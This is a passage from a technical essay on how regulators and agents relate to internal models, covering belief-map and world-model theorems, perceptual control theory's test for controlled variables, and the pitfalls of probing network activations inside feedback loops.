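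To read the waves from the rock, however, someone would need an endless list matching clock states to wave heights, and the knowledge would be in that list. The same problem can arise with probes, because a probe flexible enough to learn such a list would itself contain the model.

On Thobani's account, a genuine model must make predictions that represent something in the target system, and an agent must be able to use them to guide its behaviour. The model may also need some ability to run offline, though not complete independence from the outside world. The controller's integrator is a doubtful case by this standard. It keeps producing output when the error is zero, but the controller does not use *u* as a prediction, because *u* is itself the push that the controller applies.

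Engineers and philosophers use the word "model" for different purposes. An engineer can reply that the internal model principle correctly specifies when one integrator is enough and when a controller needs two, whatever we call them. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't justify citing the principle as proof that a brain or a network must contain predictions.

### Belief maps

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that some models are trivial and prove a theorem that allows for them. In their deterministic setup, the agent's internal state fixes its action at each time step. The environment responds by moving to a new state and sending back a sensor value, and the agent's next state depends on its old state and that value.

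An observer first chooses a *good set*, the combinations of internal state *x* and environment state *y* that count as success. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. If such a set exists, the agent is a good regulator. The observer can then define a *belief map*:

*ψ(x)* = all environment states *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in the regulating set

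Whenever the agent is in state *x*, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states in *ψ(x)*.

For example, a thermostat with one bit of memory switches the heater on when the room reaches 19 degrees, switches it off at 21, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The good set contains every combination with a temperature from 19 to 21.

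| Bit and temperature now | What happens | Bit and temperature next |
|---|---|---|
| on, 19 | The room warms and the bit stays on | on, 20 |
| on, 20 | The room warms and the bit switches off | off, 21 |
| off, 21 | The room cools and the bit stays off | off, 20 |
| off, 20 | The room cools and the bit switches on | on, 19 |

These four combinations form the regulating set. This set pairs "on" with 19 and 20, so the observer reads "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. Likewise, the observer reads "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

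These beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20 and knows the heater is on will expect 20 or 21 next. If the sensor then reads 21, the reasoner concludes that the room is at 21, while the thermostat switches off and its belief becomes "20 or 21". If the sensor reads 20, the reasoner concludes that the room is at 20, while the thermostat stays on and its belief is still "19 or 20". In both cases the thermostat's belief is less precise than the reasoner's, which the theory allows, but it includes the true temperature.

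The theorem holds because this works for any regulating set. If the current combination is in the set, the next one is too, so the environment's new state is always among those that the belief map assigns to the agent's new internal state. The regulating set also lies inside the good set, so the agent always "believes" that its goal is satisfied. Conversely, consistent beliefs of this kind yield a regulating set. Good regulation and the belief interpretation are therefore equivalent, and the theorem applies even if the regulator is neither optimal nor simple.

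Whether a probe seems to find the temperature in the thermostat's bit can depend on how the researcher scores it. The temperature is 20 for half of the cycle, 19 for a quarter and 21 for a quarter, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Knowing the bit leaves two equally likely temperatures, an entropy of 1 bit, so the bit carries 0.5 bit of information about the temperature. A probe that had to name the exact temperature would be right half the time, no better than always guessing 20. A probe that predicted the average temperature for each setting of the bit, 19.5 or 20.5, would have half the average squared error of always guessing 20.

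Virgo and colleagues contrast such cases with a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore a constant belief map. The theorem permits the observer to say that the doorstop always believes the door is where it should be, but a probe has nothing to decode because nothing inside the doorstop varies. A detective whose beliefs change with every clue is at the other extreme. The theorem covers both, and most animals and machines fall somewhere between them.

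The running controller is closer to the detective's end than one might expect. Suppose the disturbance is constant and *y* must stay between −1 and 1 to remain in the good set. Because *y* halves at every step, it stays in that range once inside. An action of −4 then corresponds to the belief that the disturbance is between 3 and 5. Baltieri and colleagues show more generally that, when a system runs without inputs, a model in the sense of the internal model principle always yields a belief interpretation of this kind. The interpretation is limited because the beliefs change over time without depending on new observations.

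Virgo and colleagues insist that the model depends partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is and how it achieves that goal. Suppose another observer of the thermostat accepts any temperature from 18 to 22 degrees, and the thermostat also switches on below 19 and off above 21. Its largest regulating set now includes cases such as "on" at 18 and at 21, so this observer can read "on" as the belief that the room is between 18 and 21. If undisturbed, the thermostat still goes through the same four combinations, so a probe trained on them would give the same result as before.

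On this account, the interpretation isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that permit it are real features of the system. For interpretability, it seems best to separate what the bit carries from what the thermostat believes. The bit carries half a bit of information about temperature over the cycle, which is a measurable fact about the thermostat and its room. Saying that the thermostat *believes* the room is at 19 or 20 describes how the whole loop works, and examining the bit alone wouldn't reveal that belief.

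### Agents that must adapt or pursue many goals

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it can make good decisions after its environment changes. The changes are interventions on the environment's variables, including some that happen only with a certain probability, and the agent knows which change has occurred. If its decisions are optimal under all of these changes, then in almost all environments those decisions determine which of the variables relevant to its success cause which others, and with what probabilities. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, they determine these relationships approximately, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

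A simplified example shows how to extract such a probability. Suppose a doctor who can't observe a disease directly should treat a patient whenever the chance of disease exceeds 0.5. We tell the doctor that with probability *q* something has given the patient the disease, and that otherwise nothing has changed. As *q* rises, a good doctor will eventually switch to treating. If this happens at *q* = 0.286, the original chance of disease must be about 0.3, because 0.286 + 0.714 × 0.3 is about 0.5. We can learn this from the doctor's decisions alone if we know what the doctor is trying to achieve.

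The theorem does not cover feedback loops, because it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this assumption, which mainly simplifies the proofs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) allows the agent's actions to change the environment, but it studies new goals instead of new environments.

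Their environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and its rules don't change. The agent receives goals made of up to *n* successive steps. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance, so *δ* measures how far it may fall short. From its choices, one can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

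*√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that never falls short, goals of 51 steps give a maximum error of 0.1, and goals of 201 steps reduce it to 0.05. For a rare transition with a probability of 0.01, goals of 51 steps give a maximum error of about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned anything useful about that transition.

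The extraction works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and watching which one it pursues. For example, suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent's first action must commit it to one of two goals, either that the door opens more than *k* times in 100 pulls or that it opens at most *k* times. A capable agent will choose the more likely outcome. If its choice switches when *k* is about 70, the door opens on about 70 percent of pulls.

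Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result does not depend on near-perfect agents, at least in small environments.

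The result does not extend to every competent agent. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can extract nothing about the transition probabilities from an optimal agent whose goals all concern the next step. A similar limit can apply to a regulator with a single goal. The controller in our running example would follow the same rule whether the disturbance kept 95 or 99 percent of its value per step, so no procedure could recover either figure from that rule.

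Even where a model can be extracted, a probe may have nothing to locate. The extraction uses only the agent's policy, which is the complete pattern of its choices across situations and goals, and doesn't look inside the agent. An agent could be a vast table that lists the right action for every history and goal. If the table is good enough, the theorem applies, and the extraction will recover the door's 70 percent probability from the agent's choices. But the agent looks up one entry at a time, and each entry contains only an action. The probability is implicit in the pattern across thousands of entries, and the agent never has a state that represents it. Real networks are not tables, but the theorem holds regardless of what is inside the agent, so it cannot rule this design out.

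Ordinary probes are also poorly suited to finding the extracted model, because they predict quantities that vary from one input to the next, such as the position of a car in its lane. The chance that a lever opens a door is the same on every input, so a probe could output it from its constant term and ignore the activations. Such information is more likely to be in the network's weights. Richens and colleagues distinguish their predictive models from representations of the current state, which are what most probing studies look for, and they do not claim that the agent uses the extracted model to plan. They also note that probing could succeed where their method fails, for instance when an agent has learned how its world works but plans too badly to show it.

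The theorem doesn't cover hidden variables, where a stored estimate would matter most, because their agent observes everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the approach to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, treats predictions as bets between two outcomes and shows that agents whose average performance is close to the best possible need something like a memory of beliefs. If two histories produce the same current sensor readings but require opposite bets, an agent in the same internal state after both will lose one of them. Of all these results, this one comes closest to guaranteeing that a probe has something to find, because the agent's internal state has to differ between the two histories when it bets. That difference could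 still be spread across the agent's whole memory in a form that a simple probe cannot read, and an agent that only has to hold one variable steady may face few bets that require it.

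## How can one tell which variable a system regulates?

Before training a probe, a researcher has to choose the variable it will predict. The natural choice is whatever the network seems to hold steady, but this can easily be the wrong variable. A network that keeps a car in its lane may be regulating the car's distance from the middle of the lane, its distance from the left-hand line, or the angle between the lines in the camera image. On a straight road of constant width, all three stay steady together. The theorem about belief maps doesn't help to identify the regulated variable, because the observer decides what counts as success.

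Psychologists have the same difficulty with people and animals, since there is no design document to consult. William Powers and his colleagues developed perceptual control theory, according to which organisms act to keep what they perceive close to internal reference values. Its main experimental method is the *test for the controlled variable*. The test relies on observing behaviour and controlling what the system senses, so a researcher could apply it to a neural network without looking at its activations.

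### The test, step by step

The test starts with a guess about which variable the system regulates. *You Say You Had a Revolution* (Marken, 2009) gives the example of a beaver building a dam, which may be trying to keep down the noise of flowing water. To test this guess, one could play the sound of water through a loudspeaker. If the noise near the beaver stays loud, the guess is wrong. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise dies away, one keeps the guess for now and tries other disturbances. Marken notes that nobody had done this systematically with beavers.

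To test whether a system regulates a variable, one has to disturb the variable, measure it, and see whether it moves less than it would without regulation. Seeing the system respond to the disturbance is not enough. As Marken points out, putting a heater next to a thermostat's sensor changes what the furnace does, but the furnace might also respond if the device controlled humidity.

We can run the whole test on the running controller as if we didn't know its rule. We propose that it regulates *y*, and the drifting *d* supplies the disturbance. If the action were frozen, nothing would oppose the disturbance, so *y* would vary exactly as *d* does, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of about 50.3. The observed variance is about 1.33, smaller by a factor of about 38.

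Finally, we stop the controller from sensing *y* by fixing its reading at zero. The action stays at its last value, each new disturbance moves *y* unopposed, and over a long run the variance returns to 50.3. We have to keep applying new disturbances at this stage because the frozen action still cancels part of the old one.

The last step is necessary because a system can steady a variable that it doesn't sense. Suppose half of the controller's action also reaches a second variable, *q = 0.5u + d*, such as the temperature in the next room. The variance of *q* is about 13.4, compared with 50.3 without the controller, so something appears to be regulating it. But the controller never reads *q*, so removing a sensor from the next room would make no difference. Blocking the controller's reading of *y* would let both variables drift.

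Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, sums up the comparison in a stability factor. His expected variance adds the variance due to the action to the variance due to the disturbance. This is how much the variable would vary if the system acted just as vigorously but without regard to the disturbance. A formula that behaves as he describes is

*S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)*

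The factor *S* is zero if the variable varies as much as expected, negative if the system's behaviour stabilises it, and positive if the behaviour destabilises it. The running controller's action has a variance of about 49.6, so the expected variance of *y* is about 99.8. This is 75 times the observed variance, so *S* is about −7.7. For *q*, which the controller stabilises only incidentally, *S* is about −1.2.

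### Powers's cursor experiments

Powers's experiments had almost the same structure as the running controller. A practised subject held a control stick and watched a cursor, a short bar of light, move up and down a screen. The cursor's position was the sum of the stick's position and a slowly varying random number that the subject couldn't see. In runs of about a minute, subjects who tried to keep the cursor level with the centre of the screen typically did so to within about 2 percent of full scale.

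The stick's position had a correlation of about −0.99 with the invisible disturbance, but usually less than 0.1 with the cursor. Marken finds this paradoxical, because the cursor was the subject's only source of information about how to move. The running controller shows the same pattern, with correlations of −0.99 and 0.04, because its action accumulates past readings. Those readings completely cause the action, even though the latest one hardly correlates with it. Powers noted that his subjects' data also suggested an action that accumulated past errors.

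In another of Powers's experiments, the screen showed four cursors, each with its own random disturbance. The stick moved all four by the same amount, but it moved the first and third in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. Powers asked the subject to choose one cursor and hold it steady. The stability factor for the chosen cursor was typically between −4 and −9. For the others it ranged from −1 to +1 in short runs and came close to zero in ten-minute runs. When Powers covered the chosen cursor, the subject lost control of it, but covering the other three had no effect.

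An observer who can't measure the disturbances can use a simpler version. Powers (1990) describes *DEMO1*, a teaching program in which a stick affects three cursors identically and the user secretly chooses one to hold level. The stick's movements alone can't reveal which cursor the user chose. The program calculates the correlation between the stick and each cursor, then picks the cursor with the lowest correlation. Powers reports that it always picks correctly.

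Subjects could also regulate variables that were harder to see. With four cursors on the screen, Powers asked them to hold constant some aspect of the display other than a single cursor's position. Most were baffled at first, but they learned to keep two cursors level with each other while both moved around, or to keep three in a straight line. He counted 16 possible variables, including the positions of the four single cursors, so an observer who tested only those four would have missed the other 12.

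### What does a fielder hold steady?

In the well-studied case of catching a fly ball in baseball, each candidate for the regulated variable corresponds to a different idea of what goes on inside the fielder. The fielder may predict where the ball will land and run there, reducing the distance to that point. Or the fielder may watch the ball's apparent rise and run so that it appears to keep rising at a steady rate.

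To see how the second idea could work, suppose a batter hits a ball with a forward speed of 20 metres per second and an upward speed of 20 metres per second. If we ignore air resistance and take gravity as 10 metres per second squared, the ball lands 80 metres away after 4 seconds. The table gives the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from a stationary fielder. This ratio is the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up.

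| Seconds after the hit | Fielder 10 m too close | Fielder at the landing point | Fielder 10 m too deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

For a fielder standing where the ball will land, the ratio rises at a constant rate. If the fielder is too close to the batter, the rise speeds up, and if the fielder is too far back, the rise slows down. A fielder can therefore reach the ball by running back when the rise speeds up and forward when it slows down. This strategy, called *optical acceleration cancellation*, requires no estimate of where the ball will land.

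On an ordinary flight, both strategies bring the fielder to the same place, but they can produce different movements if the ball's speed changes unexpectedly. Suppose its forward speed drops to 10 metres per second at the top of its flight, so that it lands at 60 metres instead of 80. A fielder who had already predicted the landing point would wait at 80 metres. A fielder cancelling optical acceleration would start running in almost at once, because the ratio would stop rising as it should. If this fielder had not moved, the ratio a second later would still be 0.50 instead of 0.75.

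Unusual ball flights can help show which variable fielders regulate. Paradoxical pop-ups are high, spinning balls whose horizontal motion speeds up again after they reach the top. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) argues that an optical strategy would lead fielders to run back and forth under such balls, as infielders do, and former major league players confirmed that this matched their experience. This is some evidence for an optical strategy, but a fielder who predicted the landing point from experience of normal balls would also misjudge these balls.

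Researchers at Brown University studied catching in a virtual environment, where they could measure every movement. Eight men and four women, all experienced players, chased simulated fly balls (Los Angeles Times, 2010). Brown University (2010) reported that the way they ran supported optical acceleration cancellation over prediction. The researchers concluded that vision guides the fielder through "a continuous coupling of visual information to movement", and that this does not require an internal model of the ball's path.

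Catching a ball, like governing a steam engine, doesn't require a model but can still be done with one. A fielder who revised a prediction many times a second would also turn soon after the ball slowed down. Fielders' responses to altered trajectories are therefore strong evidence against a single early prediction, but much weaker evidence against one that the fielder keeps updating.

Researchers who agree that fielders use an optical strategy still disagree about which variable they control. In Mindreadings' *Comparison of Baseball Catching Models*, a computer simulation, a model fielder that controls optical velocity catches many balls that a model controlling optical acceleration misses. The two variables are hard to tell apart because holding optical velocity constant also keeps optical acceleration at zero, but a disturbance can separate them. If a gust raises the ball's apparent rate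 of climb from 0.25 to 0.30 per second, a fielder controlling velocity will bring it back to 0.25, while one controlling acceleration will let it stay at 0.30. Finding out which model people resemble requires measuring how they respond to such disturbances, which the simulation doesn't do. Marken wrote in 2009 that nobody had yet done the appropriate tests, although one study had come close by using the irregular flight of a Frisbee.

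### Where the test can mislead

To tell apart candidate variables that vary together, a researcher needs a disturbance that affects them differently. In the driving example, the researcher could widen the lane from 3.6 to 4.2 metres by moving the right-hand line. A network that keeps the car in the middle of the lane would move it 0.3 metres to the right, while one that keeps it a fixed distance from the left-hand line would not move it. Until someone tries this, both candidates pass the test equally well. Marken calls a successful result tentative because there may always be another candidate that nobody has thought of.

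Weak regulation is hard to distinguish from a side effect. The memoryless controller from the first section, which sets its action to −0.5 times the latest reading, reduces the variance of *y* from 50.3 to about 22.6, a factor of 2.2. The running controller reduces the variance of *q* by a factor of 3.8 without sensing it. Therefore, no cut-off on the size of the reduction would classify both cases correctly. The memoryless controller's stability factor, about −0.6, is also within the range Powers found for uncontrolled cursors in short runs. Longer runs and blocking the sensor would help more than a stricter threshold.

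A controlled variable can also vary widely if its reference value changes. Powers asked subjects to use a stick to move a cursor in a slow rhythm of their own choosing. When he added a disturbance, the cursor largely kept to its rhythm while the stick moved erratically. Someone who measured only the cursor's variance might have concluded that nobody was controlling it. The better measure is how far the disturbance pushes the variable from the path it would otherwise have taken.

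Systems with several ways of acting can regulate several variables at once, and these may conflict. Powers's subjects had only one stick, so they could hold only one aspect of the display steady at a time. A driving network that steers, accelerates and brakes might keep to a set speed on an open road but slow down to preserve the gap to a slower car. If a researcher tests the network only in traffic, it will appear not to regulate speed.

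Regulation may also appear only under certain disturbances. A thermostat set to 20 degrees and connected to a heater but no air conditioning does nothing to stop a room at 25 degrees from getting warmer. Someone who tested it during a heatwave would see no resistance and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't regulate temperature. The same mistake is possible with any network tested under a narrow range of conditions, since a failure to resist a few disturbances doesn't show how it would respond to others.

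### Applying the test to neural networks

The test should be easier to run on artificial agents in simulated environments than on people, because the researcher can move any object and block any input. Roachford (2023), in *Ensoul*, proposes using the test to understand artificial networks built from units that regulate their own energy, but leaves the experiments for later work.

Gulrez and Mansell (2021), in *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games*, instead chose the variable themselves. They hand-built an untrained agent that keeps the distance between paddle and ball at zero. In Breakout its best score was 862, compared with 401 for DQN, a well-known trained agent. A simple regulator can evidently play such games well, but comparing scores doesn't identify the variable that DQN regulates. Neither work applies the test to a trained network.

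An experiment like the one with the fielder could show whether a trained agent keeps its paddle level with the ball or moves it to where the ball will arrive. The researcher would hold the ball's current position fixed and change only its direction. An agent that follows the ball's position would keep its paddle still until the ball moved, while one that uses the arrival point would respond immediately. An immediate response would give the researcher a reason to train a probe for the arrival point.

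A thorough test identifies which variable a system regulates, but it does not show whether or how the system encodes that variable. The best possible controller from the previous section, which has an offline model of the disturbance, reduces the variance of *y* by a factor of about 50. The running controller has no such model and reduces it by a factor of 38, so both pass the test easily.

Powers found a similar limit in his own data. In one experiment he changed the stick so that it moved the cursor by different amounts at different positions. The subjects' movements then followed the mathematical inverse of the change, as they had to for the cursor to stay in place, and most subjects noticed nothing unusual. The relation between disturbance and action therefore reflected the apparatus and gave very little information about the person holding the stick. Simulated subjects gave the same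 results whether their internal rules were linear or nonlinear, and one with three levels of control differed from a real person only in its first move.

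## What does a probe's success or failure show inside a feedback loop?

Researchers who know which variable a network regulates usually train a probe to look for it in the activations. Most evidence on how reliable probes are comes from work on language, where the network doesn't change the sentence it reads. A regulator does change the quantities that the probe has to predict, so a probe can score highly on a variable that the regulator never senses and fail on the one it regulates.

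### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose we want to find the car's distance from the middle of the lane in the activations of the driving network. We let the network drive many times in a simulator, record the activation *h* and the true distance *z* at each step, and fit a linear probe, the weighted sum *w · h + b*, to predict *z*. A nonlinear probe instead passes *h* through a small neural network, usually with one or two hidden layers. We then score the probe on held-out data, which we did not use for fitting:

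*R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of z)*

A perfect probe has an *R²* of 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average has an *R²* of 0. If the target is a category, such as a word's part of speech, researchers usually report the percentage of correct answers instead.

Probes trained on data from a feedback loop should be tested on whole runs held out from training, because neighbouring time steps within a run are nearly identical. Over 1,000 steps, two unrelated sequences that drift as slowly as the controller's disturbance will typically have a correlation of about 0.3 by chance, so one appears to explain roughly a tenth of the variance of the other. If we instead hold out random time steps from the same run, the held-out data will contain the same chance correlation, and the test won't reveal it.

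### Why a high score is weak evidence

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task itself, using the activations only to tell its inputs apart. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language network. For comparison, they also had probes predict random labels, with each distinct word keeping the same label wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang call the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on random labels its *selectivity*.

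| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the large nonlinear one does almost as well on meaningless labels. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but it was more selective on the second.

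Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for weak probes that such results encouraged. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

*I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)*

which is the uncertainty about a label *T* minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation *R*. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, so the best-scoring probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. But the argument has an awkward consequence. A network computes its activations from the sentence, and processing cannot add information, so the activations contain no more information about the label than the sentence did. The same holds for a regulator. Its activations can't contain more information about a disturbance than its starting state and its sensor record do, unless it has some other source.

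A network can make information easier to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted coded message, which contains the enemy's plans but is useless to anyone who can't decipher it. The paper defines *usable information* as how much the best predictions from a chosen family of predictors improve when the predictors receive the data. Deciphering the message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it increases the usable information for a reader. For linear probes with a suitable measure of error, usable information is *R²* multiplied by the variance of the target. "Decodable" therefore always means "decodable by this kind of probe". *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) and *Pareto Probing* (2020) address the same difficulty by considering a probe's complexity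 as well as its accuracy.

Even information that a simple probe can extract may play no part in the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. In one of these networks, a probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data and 50 percent for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the same type of network was trained on the ordinary data from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent, which was still above chance.

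These criticisms are several years old, and researchers now largely account for them. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses random word labels, as Hewitt and Liang proposed. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks, the simplest adequate probe, and repetition across random seeds and data splits. They consider probing a good way to generate hypotheses and detect information, but not evidence that a network uses that information. They require interventions, such as removing the decoded information, to show that.

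Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that most probes still learn from labelled answers, so a probe may have learned the task itself. Their own method trains a language model further with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct, and measures how much the model improves. This avoids leaking the answers through the reward, but it measures what training can bring out of a whole model. A study of a regulated variable needs to identify what a particular activation represents, which this method does not do.

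### What a probe finds in the running controller

The running controller has only one internal number, *u*, so a linear probe has very little room to learn the task by itself. We can also calculate exactly how well the probe will do. Over a long run the variances and covariances stop changing, so we can solve for them by setting each one equal to its value at the next step.

The disturbance follows *d(t+1) = 0.99 d(t) + w(t)*, and the kicks *w* have a variance of 1. Therefore

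*Var(d) = 0.9801 Var(d) + 1*, which gives *Var(d)* = 50.25.

The regulated variable follows *y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) − 0.01 d(t) + w(t)*. Multiplying this by the rule for *d* and averaging gives

*Cov(y, d) = 0.495 Cov(y, d) − 0.0099 Var(d) + 1*, so *Cov(y, d)* = 0.995.

Squaring the rule for *y* and averaging gives

*Var(y) = 0.25 Var(y) − 0.01 Cov(y, d) + 0.0001 Var(d) + 1*, so *Var(y)* = 1.327.

Because *u = y − d*, the remaining quantities follow by addition and subtraction:

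- *Var(u) = Var(y) + Var(d) − 2 Cov(y, d)* = 49.59
- *Cov(u, d) = Cov(y, d) − Var(d)* = −49.26
- *Cov(u, y) = Var(y) − Cov(y, d)* = 0.332

For a linear probe with a single input, *R²* is the squared covariance of the input and the target, divided by the product of their variances. For the disturbance this is 49.26² / (49.59 × 50.25), or about 0.97. For the regulated variable it is 0.332² / (49.59 × 1.327), or about 0.002.

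The probe thus recovers almost all of the disturbance, which the controller never senses, and almost none of the regulated variable, the only thing the controller senses. Both results come from good regulation. To keep *y* near zero, the action *u* has to mirror the disturbance *d*, so *u* varies about as much as *d* does. This leaves *y* with very little variation, most of it due to the latest kick, which has not yet affected *u*. By Xu and colleagues' measure, the linear usable information in *u* is about 48.9 for the disturbance and 0.002 for the regulated variable. Even a perfect probe could reach only 1.33 for *y*, which is its total variance.

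The probe's scores also depend on the controller's environment. They can change even if the controller's rule stays the same and we vary only how much of the disturbance persists from one step to the next.

| Share of the disturbance kept per step | *R²* for the disturbance | *R²* for the regulated variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.002 |

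A researcher who tested the controller against rapid, unrelated kicks would report that *u* contains some information about *y* and none about *d*, while one who tested the same controller, with nothing inside it changed, against slow drift would report that *u* contains some information about *d* and none about *y*.

### An estimate of the disturbance, or the action that cancels it?

One could conclude from the score of 0.97 that the controller represents the disturbance. Its state *−u* is a running average of past disturbances, which is a reasonable way to estimate a slowly drifting quantity, and regulation succeeds only because *−u* closely matches the disturbance.

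Anything that cancels a disturbance has to match it. In Powers's cursor experiments, the position of the control stick had a correlation of about −0.99 with the invisible disturbance, so a probe on the stick would have decoded the disturbance as well as the probe on *u* did, even though the stick doesn't estimate anything. The subject's brain might contain an estimate that the stick follows, but the decoding result would be the same whether or not it did.

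The two interpretations correspond to different designs. In the first, which the running controller uses, the controller stores only its action and adjusts it with each reading. In the second, the controller stores an estimate *e* of the disturbance, raises it by half of *y − r* at each step, and sets its action to *r − e*. With the reference value *r* fixed at zero, the action is *−e*, and the two controllers behave identically under every disturbance. Their stored numbers differ only in sign, so a linear probe works equally well on both. To tell the designs apart, we need to vary something that was constant when we collected the data.

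### Probes that work only in steady conditions

The best linear probe for the disturbance is approximately *−u*, the negative of the controller's output. Its error is the regulated variable *y*, so the probe is accurate if and only if the controller keeps *y* close to zero.

If the disturbance suddenly jumps by 20, the probe's reading at first reflects none of the jump. Its error then falls to about 10 at the next step and about 5 at the one after. Its typical error in the steady-state data was only 1.15, and held-out runs from the same conditions would have given about the same figure. A limit on the action would cause a lasting error. If *u* can't go below −10 and the disturbance stays at 15, the probe will keep reading about 10 while *y* stays at 5. This is a problem for a safety monitor, because the readings are least accurate when the system is losing control.

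A probe can also recover only the network's own output. In a steady crosswind, the driving network has to hold the steering wheel at an angle that depends on the wind, so a probe for wind speed on a late layer may just be decoding the steering command. A sensible test is whether the activations predict the wind better than the steering angle alone does. In the running controller, the activations can't do better, because the state and the action are the same number.

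*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes a related problem. A language model made choices in small worlds described in text, and Sion probed its activations for the continuation it had not chosen. The probe identified this continuation in both members of a matched pair only 2 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for a baseline given only the text and the model's choice. Sion then realised that the target could be worked out from the choice by elimination, so even a good score would have meant little. A repaired version changed the unchosen continuation while keeping the choice and the candidates' labels the same. The probe's accuracy was then 52.1 percent, not distinguishable from the 50 percent expected by chance.

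### What a low score can miss

Sion does not conclude from this result that the model had no representation of the other path, because a failed probe shows only that this particular probe failed under those conditions. There are particular reasons for this caution when the system is a regulator.

A probe can score poorly inside a feedback loop because the regulated variable varies too little. Suppose an activation encodes the car's distance from the middle of the lane with a typical error of 0.1 metres. If the car typically wanders by 1 metre, a probe on this activation has an *R²* of 0.99. If the network keeps the car within a typical 0.1 metres, the *R²* is only 0.5, although the encoding is just as precise. Reporting the error in metres as well as *R²* would avoid mistaking this lack of variation for a poor encoding.

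Information can also be spread over time. The controller's state at one step has an *R²* of 0.002 for the regulated variable, and so does its state at the following step. Together they determine it exactly, because the controller's rule rearranges to

*y(t) = 2 (u(t) − u(t+1))*

In the worked example, *u* went from −2.00 to −3.23 between steps 1 and 2. Twice the difference is 2.46, the value of *y* at step 1. A probe that reads only a single step cannot detect this relationship. The controller never computes the difference, just as the linkage of Watt's governor never combines the arms' angle with their acceleration. The two-step probe does the subtraction itself, so its success shows only where the information is.

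Nonlinear codes cause a similar failure. If a unit holds the signed distance from the middle of the lane, positive to the right and negative to the left, a linear probe for the size of the deviation will score zero as long as both sides are equally common. A probe that can take absolute values will score perfectly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear code can carry a lot of information but little that a restricted predictor can use. A more flexible probe would find that information, but using one brings back Hewitt and Liang's worry about what the probe is learning by itself.

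### How engineers deal with feedback

Control engineers have a similar problem, called *closed-loop identification*, when they want to learn how a plant responds to its inputs but can't switch off its controller. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) explains that feedback makes the plant's input correlate with the disturbances at its output, which does not happen when the input is set independently.

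The resulting error can be large. In the running controller, raising the action by one unit raises *y* by one unit. Suppose an engineer who doesn't know this fits the formula *y = g u* to a long record of normal operation. The best-fitting *g* is *Cov(u, y) / Var(u)*, or about 0.007, so the action appears to have almost no effect. This happens because whenever the action is large, a large disturbance acts in the opposite direction.

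This is an example of the *direct approach*, which in the lecture slides from Linköping University means using only the recorded input and output and ignoring any feedback. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, found that a suitable model of the noise can remove the bias. Suppose the engineer knows that 99 percent of the disturbance persists. Subtracting 0.99 times each previous value from the current one gives

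*y(t) − 0.99 y(t−1) = g [u(t) − 0.99 u(t−1)] + w(t−1)*

The last term is a new disturbance that the controller had not sensed when it set *u(t)*, so it is unrelated to the term in brackets. An ordinary fit therefore now gives the correct *g* of 1. This works because the loop has a one-step delay, which *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) lists among the usual assumptions.

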